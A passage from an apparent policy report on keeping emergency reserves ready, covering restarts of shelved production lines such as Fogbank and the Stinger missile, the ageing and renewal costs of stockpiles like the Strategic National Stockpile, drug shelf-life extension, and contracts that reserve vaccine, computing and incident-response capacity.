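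The RAND figures may be too optimistic in other ways. Some come from proposals for restarts that had not happened, such as that of the Navy's S-3 aircraft, and a manufacturer bidding for a restart has good reason to understate the cost. In every case, the original firm still existed and could hire trained workers. Birkler warned that restarts might go worse if the industry declined and its skilled workers dispersed.

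Birkler advises planning a line's closure on the assumption that nobody who works there now will be available later. The workshop listed 40 things worth keeping, 26 of them essential, and only three of the essential ones were expensive to store: assembly tools, master gauges and unique machine tools. Rockwell spent about $10 million of its own money storing tools from the first B-1 programme, and estimated that this later saved about $1 billion. Birkler thought careful preservation could even cost less than disposing of tools under government rules. For the C-17 transport, however, RAND concluded in 2012 that immediate disposal was usually cheaper for tools useful only in building more aircraft.

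In the most thorough example, a large aerospace firm assigned 50 to 75 people to preserving know-how for about 18 months. Another 25 followed the last aircraft down the line, filmed the critical operations and noted every difference between the plans and what workers did. The firm also asked all its production workers what they would want to pass on. Nobody knows how much these steps would help a restart, because the programmes that did restart had taken very few of them when they closed.

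### Fogbank

Fogbank is a secret material used in the W76, a nuclear warhead carried by American submarines. The government made it in the 1980s, stopped in the 1990s, and dismantled the production facilities except for a small pilot plant. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, decided to make it again. By then, according to GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), almost all the experts had retired or left, and the agency had few records of the process.

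NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It planned to open a new factory early enough to allow two years of practice, to experiment in the pilot plant meanwhile, and to consider a substitute material. But the factory opened about a year late, and the experiments lost their funding for a time. The agency also dropped the substitute, partly because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could make it again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, the agency had warned that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

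In March 2007 NNSA discovered problems in the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. GAO counted $69 million in extra costs: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute after all, and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant and its technicians ready while they had nothing to assemble.

Los Alamos explained the cause in *Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained* (2009). According to a summary by the website Historic Mysteries, the new process cleaned the ingredients with methods that did not exist when workers first made Fogbank. The cleaning removed a substance that had left an impurity in the finished material. Fogbank needed that impurity to work properly, which the original workers hadn't known.

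Retired workers could not have explained something they never knew, and better records would have helped only if someone had happened to note how impure the ingredients were. Continuous production would probably have revealed the problem, because the first batch made from cleaner ingredients would have come out wrong while the old process was still running for comparison.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American advocacy group, read GAO's report as evidence of bad management rather than missing expertise. GAO notes that the factory and the warheads were each about a year late. Both explanations seem partly right, since the loss of knowledge made two years of practice necessary and bad management used up half of that time. NNSA eventually solved the problem and described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

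### Stinger

In 1993 Birkler listed the Stinger, a shoulder-fired anti-aircraft missile, among 35 weapons for which restarting production later would be a reasonable plan. The United States needed more Stingers in 2022, when it sent large numbers of them to Ukraine. By then the Pentagon had not bought any for about 18 years, and the manufacturer, Raytheon, was making only a few for a foreign customer.

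Raytheon's president, Wes Kremer, told Defense One in June 2023 that the company had brought back retired employees in their seventies to teach new staff how to build the Stinger missile. They worked from plans drawn up during the Carter administration. Redesigning the missile for modern production would have meant certifying it again, which takes years. Some electronic parts were no longer sold, however, and had to be redesigned anyway. Kremer expected the first new missiles to take about 30 months, close to RAND's average for aircraft.

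Retired experts are a cheap reserve, but Raytheon was lucky to have them. Someone who was 55 when working on the Pentagon's last order was 73 when the next one came. If the war had started ten years later, the company might have found very few people to call.

### Which remedies are worth paying for

Managers can slow the loss of know-how in four main ways. The staff costs below assume $250,000 per person per year.

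| Remedy | Approximate cost | Evidence that it works |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings and records | $28 million to $38 million for the aerospace firm's team | Manufacturers recommend it; no good test in a restart |
| Retained specialists | $2.5 million to $3.8 million a year for 10 to 15 people | Several restarts went better because the original maker still did repairs |
| Small regular batches | $600 million a year for ten M-1 tanks a month | The L-1011 data, which show that recent production matters most |
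| Periodic rebuilding | One batch and one restart each time | Mixed; Army ammunition lines restart often and still have trouble |

Recordings are useful for training, but they can't answer questions or correct a beginner's grip. Los Alamos National Laboratory has made more than 100 recordings of its experts over eight years but still puts new designers through a three-year course that can take 20 hours a week.

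Specialists can answer questions, and they stay in practice if they have real work. The makers of the C-5 and the S-3 kept making spare parts and doing maintenance after their production lines closed. A team of 10 to 15 could also keep the drawings up to date as the armed forces modify the weapon. For most shelved products, this option looks like the best value of the four, although the evidence is anecdotal.

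Small batches preserve less skill than one might expect. If 4% of experience fades each month, a line that builds one aircraft a month eventually settles at the experience of 25 aircraft, even if it built hundreds before, because the 4% it loses each month equals the one aircraft it adds. A line that builds five a year, like the slow F-22 line discussed earlier, settles at about ten. RAND's restarted lines began at roughly that level after being closed for years. The comparison is loose, but it suggests that the main benefits of a very slow line are keeping suppliers in business and giving early warning when an ingredient changes, which can still be worth a lot. For the M-1 tank, Birkler cites an estimate of $1 billion to bring closed factories back to full production. The same money would pay for only 20 months of slow production at $5 million a tank. He concluded that closing is usually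 cheaper if the expected gap is two years or more.

Making one batch every three years would preserve even less manual skill, since 77% of the experience would fade between batches. But it would reveal which records are wrong and which suppliers are gone while people who made the last batch are still around to help. This isn't worth the money for a bomber, but it probably is for a material like Fogbank, which is made in small batches by a process nobody fully understands.

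### What AI can recover

Software is easier to preserve than a production line. A cloned-voice detector finished in 2026 will still run in 2036 if someone keeps a computer that can run it. But its owner can lose the source code (the version programmers read and edit) or everyone who understood it.

In 2026 hobbyists showed how much of this know-how AI can recover. They used it to rebuild the source code of commercial video games from the finished programs, a job that used to take teams of volunteers years, as 404 Media reported that October in *Video Game Reverse Engineering Community Shuts Down*. TechSpot's *Decompilation on Steroids* (2026) explains that the task suits AI agents because they can check the result automatically against the original. An agent writes source code, converts it into machine instructions, compares these with the game's own and tries again if they differ.

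An exact match would also preserve any quirk that matters for reasons nobody knows, as the impurity in Fogbank did. The owner of a shelved detector should therefore store the finished program with its test recordings and the results it gave on them, so that a later AI can check its work against them. Rebuilt code still won't show why the developers made their choices, such as where to set the alarm threshold.

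Physical processes can't be compared as easily or completely. Each attempt at making a vaccine or a warhead material uses up ingredients and time, and laboratory tests cover only the properties that someone has thought to measure. A batch of Fogbank could pass every one of those tests and still lack the impurity. The CIADM vaccine plants struggled despite having working equipment, because their staff had too little practice at commercial volumes.

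A new AI tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory lets researchers search more than two million weapons documents, although it cannot find knowledge that was never written down. Better computing can also reduce the need for the old knowledge. According to GAO, simulations improved enough between 2001 and 2007 to give NNSA more confidence in a substitute for Fogbank.

Judgement about adversaries is hard to recover because it goes out of date. A bank's fraud investigator learns from recent cases which odd calls are worth stopping, and criminals change their methods in response. An AI that perfectly reproduced investigators' judgements from 2026 would also miss what they missed, and by 2030 criminals would have found most of those gaps. New judgements are also slow to check, because a bank may not learn for months, or ever, that a call it let through was fraudulent.

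AI systems may become better than people at deciding what counts as suspicious, but they would need the same supply of recent cases. A bank can store the detector's code for years, provided that whoever makes these decisions keeps working on current fraud.

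## How stockpiles age and what it costs to renew them

A stockpile is the fastest kind of reserve to activate, but its owner has to keep buying replacements because medicines expire, elastic degrades and batteries go flat.

### The Strategic National Stockpile

The main American medical reserve is the Strategic National Stockpile. It holds antibiotics, vaccines, antivirals, nerve agent antidotes, treatments for radiation sickness, ventilators and protective equipment, and many of these have no ordinary market. The Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), part of the federal health department, runs it. According to ASPR's *Justification of Estimates for Appropriations Committee* (2026), the inventory was worth $11.9 billion in fiscal year 2025. Congress gave the stockpile $980 million that year and $1 billion for 2026.

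ASPR's *Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise Multiyear Budget* (2026) divides the 2025 funding into about $475 million for products, $352 million for what it calls sustainment, and $152 million for operations and support. The product figure doesn't separate replacements from new kinds of product, so replacements took at most 48% of the total.

About three quarters of the stockpile's spending on countermeasures from 2015 to 2021, excluding Covid-19 money, went to smallpox and anthrax, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Strategic National Stockpile*. For roughly the same period, GAO found that the stockpile held most of the types of product its reviewers had recommended, but often in smaller quantities than they had recommended, which officials attributed to the budget.

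### The renewal rule

Suppose a stockpile would cost V to replace and its contents last T years. If the owner bought them in equal yearly batches, one batch expires each year, so the yearly holding cost is

V/T + S

where S covers storage, inspection and maintenance. A $1 billion inventory with a five-year life costs $200 million a year to renew. With a ten-year life it costs $100 million.

S can be large too. ASPR closed three warehouses in 2025, two for protective equipment and one for ultra-cold products, and expected this to free $48 million in 2026.

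The rule gives an average, but actual renewal costs can vary widely from year to year. A government that fills its warehouses all at once after a scare pays nothing for renewal for several years, then has to pay the whole $1 billion in one go. If it sets the stockpile's budget during those early years, the budget will be far too small.

By this rule the American stockpile looks underfunded. At $475 million a year, ASPR would take 25 years to replace $11.9 billion of inventory. If everything lasted ten years, replacement alone would cost $1.19 billion a year, more than the entire budget. The real gap is probably smaller, because some equipment lasts longer than drugs do, a separate fund called Project BioShield buys the first supplies of many new products, and ASPR may not want to replace everything it holds. Still, ASPR plans to replace only the "highest priority expiring products" in 2027.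 It estimates that the stockpile needs $2.05 billion that year, including $1.5 billion for products. Spending that much on products every year would renew the present inventory in about eight years, but ASPR made the estimate without considering competing priorities, and some of the money would buy products that are new to the stockpile.

Successful research can raise the cost of renewing a stockpile, because once regulators approve a product that Project BioShield has been buying, the stockpile may have to take over the cost of replacing it. The stockpile took over two products in 2025 and may take over up to eleven more by 2029. ASPR expects the yearly cost of replenishing these thirteen to rise from $126 million in 2025 to $947 million in 2029, nearly as much as the stockpile's whole budget today. It warns that products without a commercial market may disappear if nobody pays to replenish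 them, and the money spent developing them would be lost. A government that funds a prototype should therefore work out V/T before development starts.

### Longer lives for old drugs

The cheapest way to cut the renewal bill is to find out that the shelf life, T, is longer than the label suggests. An expiry date marks only how long the manufacturer has shown that a drug stays good, which is one to five years for most American drugs, so the drug may last longer.

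In 1986 the Defense Department and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) set up the Shelf-Life Extension Program to test stockpiled drugs near their expiry dates. Participating agencies pay a fee. According to FDA's *Expiration Dating Extension*, only federal stockpiles qualify, so a state can't use the programme even if it stores the same antibiotic under the same conditions. The programme mainly covers prescription drugs that the government buys in very large quantities or that have few other buyers, and it generally excludes biological products such as vaccines.

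The programme tests each manufactured batch, or lot, separately. An agency sends sealed containers to an FDA laboratory. For tablets, chemists check appearance, potency, impurities, water content and how well the tablets dissolve. For autoinjectors, which soldiers use to inject themselves, they also check the mechanism. A lot that fails any test can no longer be used. If it passes, a chemist fits a trend line to each measurement, using all the lot's earlier results, and estimates when it will leave the permitted range. The lot gets a new expiry date only if every measurement is predicted to stay within range for more than another year. The laboratory tests it again before that date.

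*Stability Profiles of Drug Products Extended beyond Labeled Expiration Dates* (Lyon, Taylor and colleagues, 2006) analysed twenty years of these tests, covering 3,005 lots of 122 products. The programme extended the expiration dates of 88% of the lots, by an average of 66 months, though results varied widely between products.

| Product | Lots tested | Lots refused any extension | Average extension of the rest |
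|---|---|---|---|
| Ciprofloxacin tablets (antibiotic) | 242 | 0 | 55 months |
| Pralidoxime autoinjectors (nerve agent antidote) | 412 | 13 | 120 months |
| Atropine autoinjectors (nerve agent antidote) | 687 | 192 | 57 months |
| Mefloquine tablets (malaria drug) | 21 | 14 | 36 months |

If lots that were refused an extension count as zero, the average extension is about 58 months. For a drug with a labeled shelf life of five years, that lowers the cost of renewing a $1 billion inventory from $200 million a year to about $102 million, before testing fees. For a drug with a two-year shelf life, the cost falls from $500 million a year to about $146 million.

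These drugs may last even longer, because only 18% of the extended lots had failed a test. The rest were still in the programme or had left it without failing, so nobody knows how long they could last. But the sample is skewed towards longer-lasting drugs, since officials choose which lots to submit and the programme dropped the ten products that did worst.

Drugs with a good record still need testing. Silver sulfadiazine cream, a treatment for burns, went eleven years without a failure before its 27th lot failed. Among the atropine autoinjectors that failed after their shelf life was extended, some lasted one extra year and others eleven. Lyon and colleagues concluded that only periodic tests of each lot can show that an old drug is still good.

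Since then, the FDA has gained more ways to extend expiry dates, including a 2013 law that covers approved products governments stockpile against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear emergencies. A new product's shelf life can also grow much longer as evidence comes in. The FDA extended the refrigerated life of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine in four steps, from three months at first to eleven months by April 2022. An estimate of a new countermeasure's holding cost based on its first label may therefore be several times too high.

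The stockpile stopped relabelling drugs with extended expiry dates in 2012, according to ASPR's *Inventory Overview*, partly because relabelling is slow and expensive and the drugs can't be shipped during it. A doctor in an emergency may therefore open a box whose printed date has passed and have to rely on a letter or a website for the new date.

The same approach works for weapons. The US Army's tests raised the average shelf life of its missile systems from 7.9 to 22.6 years, according to Design World, an engineering magazine. This increase cuts the yearly cost of replacement by 65% under the renewal rule.

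### Two failures in 2020

When Covid-19 arrived, the stockpile was short of N95 respirators, close-fitting masks that filter out at least 95% of fine particles. The shortage had little to do with expiry dates. The stockpile sent out about 85 million respirators during the 2009 influenza pandemic and never replaced most of them. In early 2020 it had about 12 million usable ones, while health officials thought a severe pandemic might require 3.5 billion in a year.

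The choice was easier to defend before the pandemic than after it. Hospitals could normally buy masks from ordinary suppliers, whereas nobody but the government would stock a smallpox drug. The renewal rule also needs a term for stock used up in emergencies. If an emergency with a yearly chance λ consumes stock worth U, the owner should expect to spend λU a year on refilling, on top of V/T. Governments often pay for the emergency itself with special funds, but refilling the stock then has to compete with everything else in an ordinary budget.

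The second failure was that more than 2,000 of the stockpile's ventilators were unavailable because a maintenance contract had lapsed in the summer of 2019, as The New York Times reported in April 2020. Counting the machines would not have revealed the problem. After a dispute over the new contract, maintenance did not resume until late January, when the virus had already reached the United States.

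Some of the remaining respirators had expired, but most old respirators still filtered well. The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, the federal agency that certifies respirators, tested nearly 4,000 from ten stockpile sites, many of them expired. About 98% still met the standards for filtration and breathing resistance. The tests did not cover fit, and even a mask with a perfect filter protects poorly if its straps have lost their stretch and air leaks in around the edges. For a simple product like this, checking the straps on a sample is much cheaper than throwing everything away on the printed date.

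### Rotation and stock held by suppliers

An owner can avoid most of the V/T bill by using the stock before it expires. A hospital that rotates its reserve takes the oldest masks for daily work and puts new deliveries at the back of the store. If it uses D masks a year and holds R, each mask waits R/D years. No masks expire unused as long as R/D is at most the mask's life minus the margin the hospital wants. With a five-year life and a one-year margin, a hospital that uses a million masks a year can hold four million. It still pays for the space and for the money tied up in the extra stock.

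Rotation works only for products with enough everyday use. Ciprofloxacin is a common antibiotic, but DVIDS's *Program Extends Drug Shelf-Life* reports that the American military held so much of it that the manufacturer refused to take back expired stock for credit, though it did so for civilian customers. For a nerve agent antidote, D is close to zero. ASPR gives priority to products that lack a commercial market, which hospitals can't rotate. Hospitals may also use the reserve during an ordinary shortage, or refuse to release it when another city needs it more.

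Alternatively, a supplier can hold the government's stock in its own warehouse and rotate it through its sales, an arrangement known as vendor-managed inventory. ASPR's *FY 2027 President's Budget Request* proposes this for most of the drug ingredients ASPR considers critical, as part of a $327 million programme that also supports American drug manufacturing. Manufacturers would still have to turn the ingredients into medicines, so this reserve would take longer to activate than a stockpile of finished tablets.

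Supplier-held stock also depends on the supplier's sales, because it stops rotating if they collapse. A surge in sales gives the supplier a strong reason to sell what it promised to keep, so the government needs a right to inspect the warehouse and count the stock. As with reserved factory capacity, the fee adds to the country's supply only if it pays for boxes that the supplier would not otherwise have held.

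### Ageing and obsolescence

A stockpiled product can become obsolete without deteriorating if the threat it has to work against changes. For example, a dose of influenza vaccine can keep its full potency in storage and still protect poorly because the virus has evolved, which no test of the dose alone would reveal.

Stored software hardly deteriorates, but it can quickly become obsolete. An attack signature, a pattern that identifies a known piece of malicious software, still catches that software years later but misses versions altered enough that they no longer match. A recovery image is a saved copy of a working computer's programs and settings, which engineers use to rebuild the machine after an attack. An image from last year lacks a year of security fixes, so a hospital that uses it may restore the vulnerability the attacker exploited. The rebuilt machine may also fail to connect to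 systems that have changed since the image was saved.

Researchers have measured how much worse detection models perform as they age. In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2019) studied programs that recognise malicious Android apps, using about 129,000 apps from 2014 to 2016. They trained the programs on the first year's apps and tested them on the next two years'. They scored each program by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a program catches most malicious apps and raises few false alarms. One well-known detector scored about 0.9 when the researchers mixed old and new apps, as earlier studies had often done, but averaged about 0.58 over the two years when it judged only apps newer than its training data.

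If the score fell at a steady rate, it lost roughly 39% a year, which matches the decay assumed earlier for the voice detector. The match is only suggestive, because an F1 score doesn't measure the chance that a prototype works, and part of the drop may come from the artificially easy first test.

The evidence on AI forgeries is more alarming but harder to turn into a yearly rate. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra et al., 2025) tested freely available detectors on forgeries that were circulating online in 2024. On a standard measure of accuracy, the detectors scored 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than they had on older test collections. Random guessing earns half of a perfect score on that measure, so a fall of this size leaves even an excellent detector close to chance. Age explains only part of the drop, because the new forgeries also differed from the old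 ones in language, subject and recording quality. Voice and video generators have improved a great deal since 2024, so a detector shelved then would probably do worse now.

The renewal rule still applies to a detector if V is the cost of one update and T is the time until its accuracy falls too far. A detector that loses 39% of its accuracy a year loses a quarter of it in about seven months. If each update costs $10 million, keeping the detector above three-quarters of its initial accuracy costs about $17 million a year.

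## Contracts that reserve future capacity

A government without its own stockpile or factory can pay a company for priority access to its output. A full reservation contract sets a yearly fee for staying ready, a price for each unit once the buyer activates the contract, a delivery deadline, and a penalty for missing it. EU FAB lacks the deadline because it leaves delivery dates to later contracts.

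### The fee a supplier will accept

A company that keeps capacity free gives up the profit it could have earned from it. Let F be the yearly fee, G the profit given up each year, H the yearly cost of staying ready, and λ the yearly chance of activation. B is the profit on the emergency order, f the chance of missing the deadline, and Z the penalty. Signing is worthwhile for the company when

F + λ(B − f·Z) ≥ G + H

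Suppose a firm has a line that can fill 100 million vaccine vials a year (all figures are invented). The line normally earns $4 million a year, and keeping it ready costs $1 million. In an emergency, the government would pay 60 cents a vial for work that costs 40 cents, giving the firm a profit of $20 million. The penalty is $10 million, and the firm estimates a 20% chance of having to pay it. If λ is 2%, the emergency order is worth $360,000 a year to the firm, so it needs a fee of at least $4.64 million.

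The fee falls sharply if the firm may keep serving its ordinary customers until the government needs the capacity. G disappears, but an interruption then costs the firm, say, $12 million in lost sales and compensation. At a 2% chance per year, the expected cost is $240,000 a year, and the minimum fee drops to $880,000. But as with any plant that is already busy, the contract adds nothing to total supply, so when the government uses the capacity, other customers' orders for medicine go unfilled.

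A $10 million penalty is too small, because the firm gains by breaking the contract once another buyer offers over 11 cents a vial more than the agreed price, and in a pandemic some buyer will. With a $100 million penalty, the rival offer would have to be about a dollar a vial higher. The larger penalty would add only $360,000 to the yearly fee, because the firm expects to pay it only rarely. But a firm worth $50 million can't pay $100 million, so the buyer also needs a right to inspect the line and see who else has booked it.

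### Who bears which risk

Governments have other ways to arrange supply in advance, and they divide the risks differently.

| Instrument | Paid before the need arises | Buyer's main risk | Supplier's main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity reservation | A yearly fee | The capacity is never needed, or fails | Readiness costs more than the fee |
| Framework contract, no minimum order | Nothing | The supplier is fully booked when orders come | Nobody orders |
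| Advance purchase commitment | Nothing until the product works | The threat fades and the buyer must still pay | Development fails |
| Pre-commercial procurement | Research costs, phase by phase | Research fails, or nobody goes on to make the product | Elimination between phases, with no promised sales |
| Emergency response fund | Money set aside | No supplier can use the money fast enough | Costs that the fund doesn't cover |
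| Compulsory priority order | Nothing | The plant can't do the work | Disrupted production and angry customers |

The EU's framework contract with Moderna lets 17 countries order up to 146 million doses of Covid-19 vaccine over as long as four years, with no minimum order, according to the European Commission's *Medical countermeasures*. Such a contract saves countries months of negotiation. Moderna receives no payment for idle machines, so the arrangement suits a product that the company already sells elsewhere.

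An advance purchase commitment is a promise to buy something that doesn't exist yet. In July 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer $19.50 a dose for 100 million doses, but only after regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The government shared the risk with Moderna by paying for some milestones before authorisation. Moderna's contract set a price of $12.50 a dose, plus $3 if authorisation came by the end of January 2021. Authorisation came six weeks before that deadline, so Moderna's doses cost $15.50 each, $4 less than Pfizer's. Part of the difference presumably compensated Pfizer for carrying the risk of failure, though the government had also paid for other parts of Moderna's work.

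Pre-commercial procurement buys research on products that nobody sells yet. In February 2026 the EU signed three such framework contracts for new influenza vaccines, with a ceiling of €225 million over 98 months. The work has three phases, with fewer contractors in each, according to HaDEA's *New EU4Health contracts signed following pre-commercial procurement scheme* (2026). This staging makes the scheme a compound option, like the staged research described earlier. The Commission had not previously used the method to take products through clinical trials, according to its announcement, *Commission invests €225 million to build next-generation protection against influenza* (2026). A vaccine that completed all three phases would still need a factory and a buyer.

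An emergency fund provides money quickly after a threat appears. In 2026, Gavi, which finances vaccines for poorer countries, approved up to $40 million from its First Response Fund for Bundibugyo vaccines. Manufacturers could use the money to add production capacity before anyone knew whether a vaccine would reach the market, according to CEPI's *From market failure to epidemic preparedness*. A product can still be delayed if the next step lacks funding, as happened that summer when there was too little money for late-stage trials.

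Compulsory orders, which the Defense Production Act allows in the United States, cost nothing in advance. They work when a plant is already running and has suitable equipment, but they can't create trained staff. Customers who lose their place in the queue bear much of the cost.

### Building before approval

Advance purchase commitments give companies too little reason to build factories early. *Investing in Vaccines to Mitigate Harm from COVID-19 and Future Pandemics* (Glennerster, Che and colleagues) reports that in 2022 a course of Covid-19 vaccine sold for less than $60 and was worth an estimated $6,200 to society. A company that builds a factory during clinical trials loses its investment if the vaccine fails, and receives only about 1% of the benefit to society if it works.

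When should a government pay for such "at-risk" building? Bown, Snyder and Staiger (2022), in *Vaccine Supply Chain Resilience and International Cooperation*, set out a model. A vaccine has a chance s of approval, and a factory takes t periods to build. Each unit of capacity costs k and makes one dose per period, worth b after production costs. Starting during the trials brings doses forward by t periods, which helps only if regulators approve the vaccine. Starting after approval avoids a useless factory if they don't. Building early is therefore better when

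s·b·t > (1 − s)·k

At a 40% chance of approval, building capacity early is worthwhile if the capacity costs less than two thirds of the benefit from the extra doses.

The same rule applies to the cloned-voice detector. Suppose an attack has begun, and the detector needs three months of final tests and three months of installation. With the earlier figures, installing it during the tests has a 70% chance of preventing $600 million of fraud, for an average gain of $420 million, and a 30% chance of wasting the $100 million installation, for an average loss of $30 million. The banks should start installing it at once, but they may need a subsidy if their customers bear most of the fraud losses.

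In the model, the best contract pays the production cost of each dose plus a subsidy for capacity. The subsidy for early capacity is due even if the vaccine fails. Only the company knows its capacity cost, k, so a subsidy large enough for the most expensive factory the government wants also goes to cheaper ones, whose owners keep the difference. Bown and colleagues assume that each dollar of public spending costs society $1.30, because taxes discourage useful activity. The government therefore offers less than it ideally would, and some worthwhile factories start late or not at all. It cuts the subsidy further if an ingredient comes from abroad, because part of the profit leaves the country and a foreign government might ban the export.

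Bown and colleagues estimate that an American Covid-19 programme would have net benefits of $467 billion under ideal conditions and $320 billion after allowing for taxes and hidden costs. The estimate falls to $125 billion if an ingredient comes from abroad and there is a 50% chance of an export ban. The probability that a firm builds early falls from 32.4% in the ideal case to 1.1% in the worst case.

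These results don't follow from the inputs in the paper, a draft labelled preliminary and incomplete. It puts the harm from the pandemic at $2,160 per person every six months, the vaccine's efficacy at 75% and the production cost at $10, so b is $1,610. Building early should therefore pay off whenever capacity costs less than about $1,070 a dose, and the stated average cost is only $13.40. With these inputs, the paper's formulas imply that more than 90% of firms would build early even in the worst case. A unit error may explain the discrepancy.

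The direction of each effect still holds, and a 50% chance of an export ban still roughly halves the expected benefit, because half of the successful vaccines never reach the buyer. If capacity really is that cheap, the case for subsidising it early is much stronger than it appears from the reported figures. Bown and colleagues propose a treaty, probably through the World Trade Organization, in which governments promise not to ban exports and to subsidise foreign suppliers as generously as their own.

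### How reservations fail

A supplier can promise the same capacity to more than one buyer. In 2021 the EU took AstraZeneca to court in Brussels after receiving far fewer vaccine doses than it expected. The EU argued that British plants named in its contract should supply it, but Britain had an earlier contract for their output. That June the court ordered the company to deliver 50 million doses by late September or pay €10 for each missing one. By then most of the harm from the delay had happened. A buyer can avoid this kind of dispute by requiring the supplier to disclose every other claim on the production line and to state in writing which buyer has priority.

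Even an exclusive claim on a plant is of little use without materials. Bown and colleagues report that virtually all the Covid-19 vaccine makers complained of shortages, which ranged from the fatty particles in messenger RNA vaccines to the plastic bags that line production tanks. Vaccine makers in India and Europe accused the United States of holding back exports. The US government denied this and said that shortages had forced it to ration supplies under the Defense Production Act. The effect on foreign buyers was much the same either way. Most companies set up separate supply chains in America and Europe, which protects against export bans but costs more than one large plant.

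The United States also paid makers of bags, vials and needles to expand, a step few other governments took. A reservation should cover these supplies too, because a shortage of them affects every reserved plant at once. Otherwise the contracts together commit plants to more than the industry can make, even though each contract looks sound by itself.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), the American agency that funds medical countermeasures, said it had to secure contract factories before private companies could "capture" them. It had no time to let other manufacturers bid, according to Pink Sheet's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*.

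### BioMaP and the argument over sustainment fees

BARDA responded to the failure of the CIADM vaccine plants by contracting with a wide group of companies instead of creating dedicated centres. It discussed the idea with industry in January 2022, when many firms were still recovering from compulsory orders. The main questions included who would pay "sustainment fees" to keep plants ready and whether companies could do commercial work that the government might interrupt, according to Pink Sheet's *Consortium Costs Debated As BARDA, Industry Discuss Plans For Next Pandemic Response*.

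GAO found in 2023 that the new programme had no sustainable source of funding, and health officials said they had half the contracting staff they needed. The Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium, or BioMaP, opened that September. Member companies compete for agreements that are exempt from the usual federal procurement rules. At an industry meeting in November, BARDA described plans for workforce training and for readiness exercises, probably yearly, according to Perkins Coie's *BARDA Shares Details About Innovative BioMaP Consortium at BARDA Industry Day 2023* (2023).

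*Sustainment of N95 Respirator Manufacturing Capacity* (2024), a BARDA request for bids, shows the terms most clearly. BARDA offered to pay manufacturers for three years to keep their lines running at no more than 10% of full output, and would take the respirators they made. Manufacturers could sell to other customers but had to divert that production in a declared emergency. After the three years, they had to maintain the capacity without federal money until September 2029 at the latest, and could not sell or close it without permission. They also had to plan how to reach full output within 120 days of notice, but BARDA did not require them to demonstrate it, which is surprising after the CIADM experience.

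Federal spending records compiled by HigherGov list a $141.3 million order, running to April 2030, for buying N95 masks and sustaining the capacity to make them. Because the total includes the masks, it doesn't show what the capacity alone costs.

The firm will charge more in the paid years to cover the unpaid ones. In the vial-filling example with ordinary customers, the firm needed $880,000 a year. If the government pays for three years and expects five, the firm will want about $1.47 million in each paid year. Once it has that money, it has little reason to spend it on staying ready in the unpaid years. It would be safer for the government to hold back part of the fee until the last year and pay it only after a successful trial run.

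BARDA has since asked for longer commitments. In August 2026 it sought companies to hold drug ingredients and turn them into finished medicines within ten days of notice. Under *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities* (2026), the agreement lasts up to five years, but the government keeps priority access for ten more. Each company must write that priority access into its corporate bylaws so that it also binds a future owner. The company must also replace lost stock at its own expense.

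The same month, BARDA opened a separate tender for pandemic influenza vaccines that comes closer to what industry wanted. It allows for "disruption fees" where government work affects commercial lines, as Apadula and Muratori explain in *BARDA Releases RFP for Pandemic Influenza Vaccine Medical Countermeasures*. Bidders must also state how many doses each line could make in 180 days. The wider argument was still open in May 2026, when a government summit listed surge capacity, warm plants and long-term purchase agreements as discussion topics, according to ASPR's *IBMSC Summit Program* (2026).

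### Reserving computers, models and responders

Defenders against an AI-enabled attack might suddenly need a lot of computing power, for instance to search critical software for flaws before attackers find them. Cloud companies already sell reservations. Amazon's cloud division charges its normal hourly rate for reserved machines whether or not the customer uses them. Reservations are so expensive because, under the signing condition, G is almost the full price when a company can sell nearly every hour of a chip's time. At an illustrative $3 an hour, keeping 1,000 AI chips on permanent reserve would cost $26 million a year.

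Interruptible use is far cheaper for computing, and a market for it exists. Amazon rents out spare machines at discounts of up to 90% but can take them back at two minutes' notice. A government could buy priority access to such a pool. Suppose it pays $6 an hour per chip, double the normal price, for 1,000 chips during a two-month emergency, and the chance of needing them is 20% a year. The expected cost is about $1.8 million a year plus a holding fee. A research job can usually stop and resume later, so interruption does much less harm than it would for a medicine. The contract has to set a minimum size for the pool, because spare machines disappear when demand is high. It should also cover a second cloud company, in case the attack disables the first.

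Computers are of limited use to defenders who can't get a strong enough model to run on them. In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had not released to the public, and up to $100 million in usage credits so that they could find and fix software flaws. Credits cover the price, and early access lets defenders practise, but a reservation contract should also guarantee a volume of use during an emergency, when other customers want the model too. It should list in advance the people whose requests the safety filters will let through. The contract could promise the strongest model that the company makes available to any outside customer. Naming a particular model would be a mistake, since it may be obsolete within months.

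Incident-response retainers are the most familiar contracts for reserving capacity in cybersecurity. A client pays a yearly fee, often for a block of hours, and the security firm promises to start work within a set time after the client calls. The EU's Cybersecurity Reserve also uses contracted private responders. Such retainers are affordable because firms commit the same engineers to many clients.

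A hypothetical firm has 100 engineers and 200 clients, each entitled to ten engineers during an attack. At $250,000 a year per engineer, each client's share of the payroll is $125,000, while employing ten engineers itself would cost $2.5 million. If 2% of the clients have an incident in a given week, they need 40 engineers and the firm can help them all. But if a new AI tool breaks into 20% of the clients in the same week, they need 400 engineers, and the firm can supply only a quarter of them.

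A penalty clause would not produce the missing 300 engineers, and employing them full time to wait would cost $75 million a year. A government that wants cover for such a week should instead reserve engineers whose ordinary work can stop for a while, such as those who test new software for banks, and pay their employers for the interruption.

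## Laws, powers and procedures drafted in advance

Engineers on retainer may still need legal authority before they can enter a hospital's network or shut down another party's AI agent. Creating that authority during an emergency can delay the response by weeks or months. Governments can do much of the legal work beforehand, and any work left undone adds to the activation time.

### Four kinds of legal readiness

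| Form | Left to do in a crisis | Case | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
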